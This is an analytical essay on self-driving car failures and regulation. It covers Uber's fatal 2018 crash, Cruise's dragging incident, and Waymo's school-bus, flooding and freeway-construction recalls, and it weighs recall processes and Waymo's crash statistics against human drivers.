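For much of this time, the car had enough room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber's car was still about 48 metres from her 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

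When the software detected an emergency, a second rule suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

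Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it less severe. At 7 m/s², and with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed, the car would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. Uber's rule made no distinction between that speed and the actual impact speed. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies.

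NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone distracted her. It does not name the software as the probable cause, but it lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor and finds that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

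Uber's earlier crashes had given little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer suppressed braking, and braked even when that could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms.

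These results are encouraging but limited. The replay used the same crash that had prompted the changes. The false-alarm result came from cars that drove no faster than 25 mph, a limit still in place in August 2019. A car braking from 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so Uber had not shown that its cars could do without the delay at 45 mph, the speed for which it had introduced the delay.

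### Pulling over with a person under the car

In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and stopped. It then lost track of her and, as a fallback, pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath.

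Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or just in front of it, and the software moved the car without establishing this. Koopman and Widen say that Cruise tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. The exact sequence was unusual, but a hazard analysis of what a car should do after hitting a pedestrian would have to include the pedestrian's location after the impact.

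Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so they would remain stationary after this kind of collision. It never resumed carrying passengers without a driver, so the revised rule had no real trial in service.

A rule that a car must always stay put would also cause problems, because a stopped car can block emergency crews. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often because a car had immobilised itself. During a blackout in the city in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars. A car that has just hit someone should stay still until it or a person has checked underneath, but a car stuck at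 a junction may need to move.

### Getting out of the school bus's way

Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best-documented case. Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains how these rules conflicted. A car would stop for the bus, the software would calculate that the car might be blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

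Both rules were reasonable. The one about priority vehicles was not new, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. That release reached most cars in mid-September. Any earlier tests of the rule had used the old predictions, so they no longer supported claims about how the cars would treat school buses.

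Waymo and outside observers noticed the problem at about the same time. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and says its own field monitoring found it. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its side while students were getting off. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the television station WXIA broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report of the Atlanta incident as the reason for opening an inquiry on 17 October. The regulator thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

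By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had collected its own evidence of 19 violations. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* puts the average at 1.5 a week during the school year.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. Safety performance indicators are meant to reveal problems this way, but the record doesn't show whether the video, the district or the company's own figures prompted the analysis. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. All affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

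Waymo linked only 12 citations to this defect, all issued between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin alone had issued 20 that school year by 1 December, so at least eight remain unexplained. The update also changed other aspects of how the cars behaved around school buses, which suggests that engineers knew of more than one weakness.

### Incidents after the fix

The district told NHTSA that five more violations took place in November, after Waymo had reported a fix, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

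That explanation doesn't fit an incident on 12 January 2026, for which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts. A Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

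The November update had changed which rule took priority, so it would not have helped here. This time the car relied on a remote worker to read the bus's signals correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It also recorded an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one from 25 March.

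On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

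Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The defective software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards includes most of a school year. NHTSA has not released the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If, for illustration, there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the 35 school weeks afterwards, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about two thirds. That would be an improvement, but the cars would still be breaking a law that requires them to stop every time.

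Waymo's statement is strong evidence that something has improved since March, if the police still cite the company as reliably as before. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of five school weeks passing without one is about 1 in 1,800. However, citations don't capture every violation. The districts in Austin and Atlanta reported violations to the police, who issued the citations, according to Education Week (2026). A city without cameras on its buses, or without staff who check the recordings, may issue none. The first event in Waymo's chronology also led to no citation. NHTSA could settle much of this by calculating how many violations Waymo's driving logs show per stopped bus its cars met, before and after each update.

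Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, and the vast majority involved human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But humans drive most of the cars in Austin, so those totals don't show who does better without data on how often each group encountered stopped buses.

### Flood water that the car had detected

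On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove in. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the flood swept it into a creek. A monitor that checked only whether the car had detected the water would have found nothing wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), again written by Waymo, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads. It doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

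EVWire's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis San Antonio flooding incident* reports that another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the city that month, which may have been an earlier warning.

Waymo restricted its service on the day the car was swept away. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix.

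The restriction failed a month later, on 20 May, when an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo said the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company said it also uses inputs other than these alerts, but evidently those didn't keep the car away either. A passenger said her taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, so the fallback also took a car into water.

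Waymo paused service in five cities over the flood risk and later reopened in Atlanta. The company didn't answer AJC's question about flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. To handle such a flood, the car needs a rule to stop when it detects deep water.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

In another failure the same spring, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its software to improve how the cars received information about closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

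NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the May events may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The April measures dealt with closures that the company could know about in advance. Even if they worked well for those closures, they may have had little effect on a car that was steering between cones to avoid something else.

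Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved how cars recognised construction zones, ranked those zones above other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be in one. Remote workers could also do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

About five months later, Waymo filed another recall, for 4,488 robotaxis, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that there is no final fix and that the cars are staying off freeways in the meantime. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, according to *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from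 the Albanian news site Albeu.

It is hard to know when a freeway fix has worked, as the dates of the first 13 entries show. All 13 happened on three days, 12 of them on two. No entries were recorded for four weeks between 19 April and 18 May, and then seven cars made the same mistake in one day. Cars tend to fail together when they meet the same badly handled construction site, and driving without meeting one provides almost no evidence. The nine days between the first installations and the return to freeways can't have provided much evidence from the road, so Waymo must have relied mainly on other tests.

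### What a recall does

Waymo owns all the cars affected by its software recalls and updates them itself, so they don't need to go to a garage. A recall adds a public record and a legal duty to report. The manufacturer must describe the defect, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy. It must then send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. If the remedy isn't ready, NHTSA asks for an amended report, as it did in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

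The recall process doesn't make a company wait for approval of its fix. A company can therefore repair a dangerous rule quickly, but an inadequate repair also reaches the road without an outside check. Waymo filed the school-bus recall 23 days after it had finished updating the cars. It returned to freeways on 25 June and described the completed remedy in an amended report dated 2 July. NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus remedy almost a year after Waymo had installed it.

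Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA usually looks for a specific behaviour or design flaw that it can link to a pattern of harmful events. It has not historically asked whether the vehicle is safer overall than a human driver. This approach suits revising a safety case, because a recall identifies a particular false claim, such as "the car stays stopped for a school bus". However, the recall report tends to describe the remedy for only one cause. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully address the problem.

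### A day to restrict, weeks to repair

Restricting where or when a car drives was much faster than changing its software:

| Failure | Who or what revealed it | First restriction | Software change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian | A fatal crash | All road tests stopped the next day | Back on the road after nine months | Speed limit of 25 mph still in place in August 2019 |
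| Waymo, school buses | Company monitoring, television, school district, police | No halt during school hours, as of January 2026 | 44 to 56 days after the first known event | Incidents until at least March 2026 |
| Waymo, flooding | A car swept into a creek | Same day | Still in development in mid-May | Another car stuck 30 days later |
| Waymo, freeway construction (May) | Recall report doesn't say | Next day | 29 to 42 days | A second recall in November |

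The recall report doesn't state whether Waymo first learned of the freeway construction problem from its own monitoring, the police or passengers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a Bay Area couple's account of speeding through a construction zone with police behind them.

Speed is a strong reason to restrict first, but the restriction has to depend on something the car can reliably determine. A map shows which roads are freeways, so a ban on freeway driving removes the danger of freeway construction while it lasts. Waymo's flood restriction needed a forecast because maps don't show where water will collect in the next hour, and it failed when the water arrived before the official alert.

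A rule based on school hours is as easy to check as one based on a map. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had complied. The incident with the remote worker happened at 7:55 a.m., within those hours, so a halt would have prevented it.

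The halt would have removed more than eight hours of service every school day, and some passengers might have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses. That is a serious objection to stopping for a year, but a weaker one to stopping for a few weeks, until the company could show from its own logs that updated cars stayed stopped for school buses.

The decision to lift a temporary restriction also needs evidence. Waymo eased its April freeway restriction once it had improved how its cars handled known closures, and the Bay Area entries followed. The danger returned because the company had accepted too narrow an explanation of what had gone wrong.

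### Waymo's crash record

Even so, Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) cites Waymo's data from 170 million miles without a human driver, which put its cars at 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports company figures from December 2025 of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

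Waymo calculates these figures by comparing its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. It counts its own crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and estimates the human rate from police crash records and mileage in the areas where it operates. Waymo chooses the comparison, and Koopman and Widen warn that a fair human baseline is hard to establish. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, for example, and robotaxis may drive on different streets or at different times. But even if Waymo had estimated the human rate of pedestrian crashes at twice its true value, its cars would still have about 85% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. BGR also notes that Ars Technica examined Waymo's reported crashes in March 2025 and found that human drivers had caused most of them.

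The record is weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, 170 million miles would fall short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to show with 95% confidence that the death rate matches that of human drivers.

The average crash rate is a good argument against taking every Waymo car off the road, but it provides almost no evidence that the cars stop for school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the defect behind its December recall, so the school bus violations the defect caused don't appear in the crash rate.

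A crash in January 2026 shows the same difference between an average and a rule. A Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026) that its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, which removes more than 85% of the impact energy. The company argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was careful enough around a school at drop-off time, which depends on how fast it should have been going before the child appeared.
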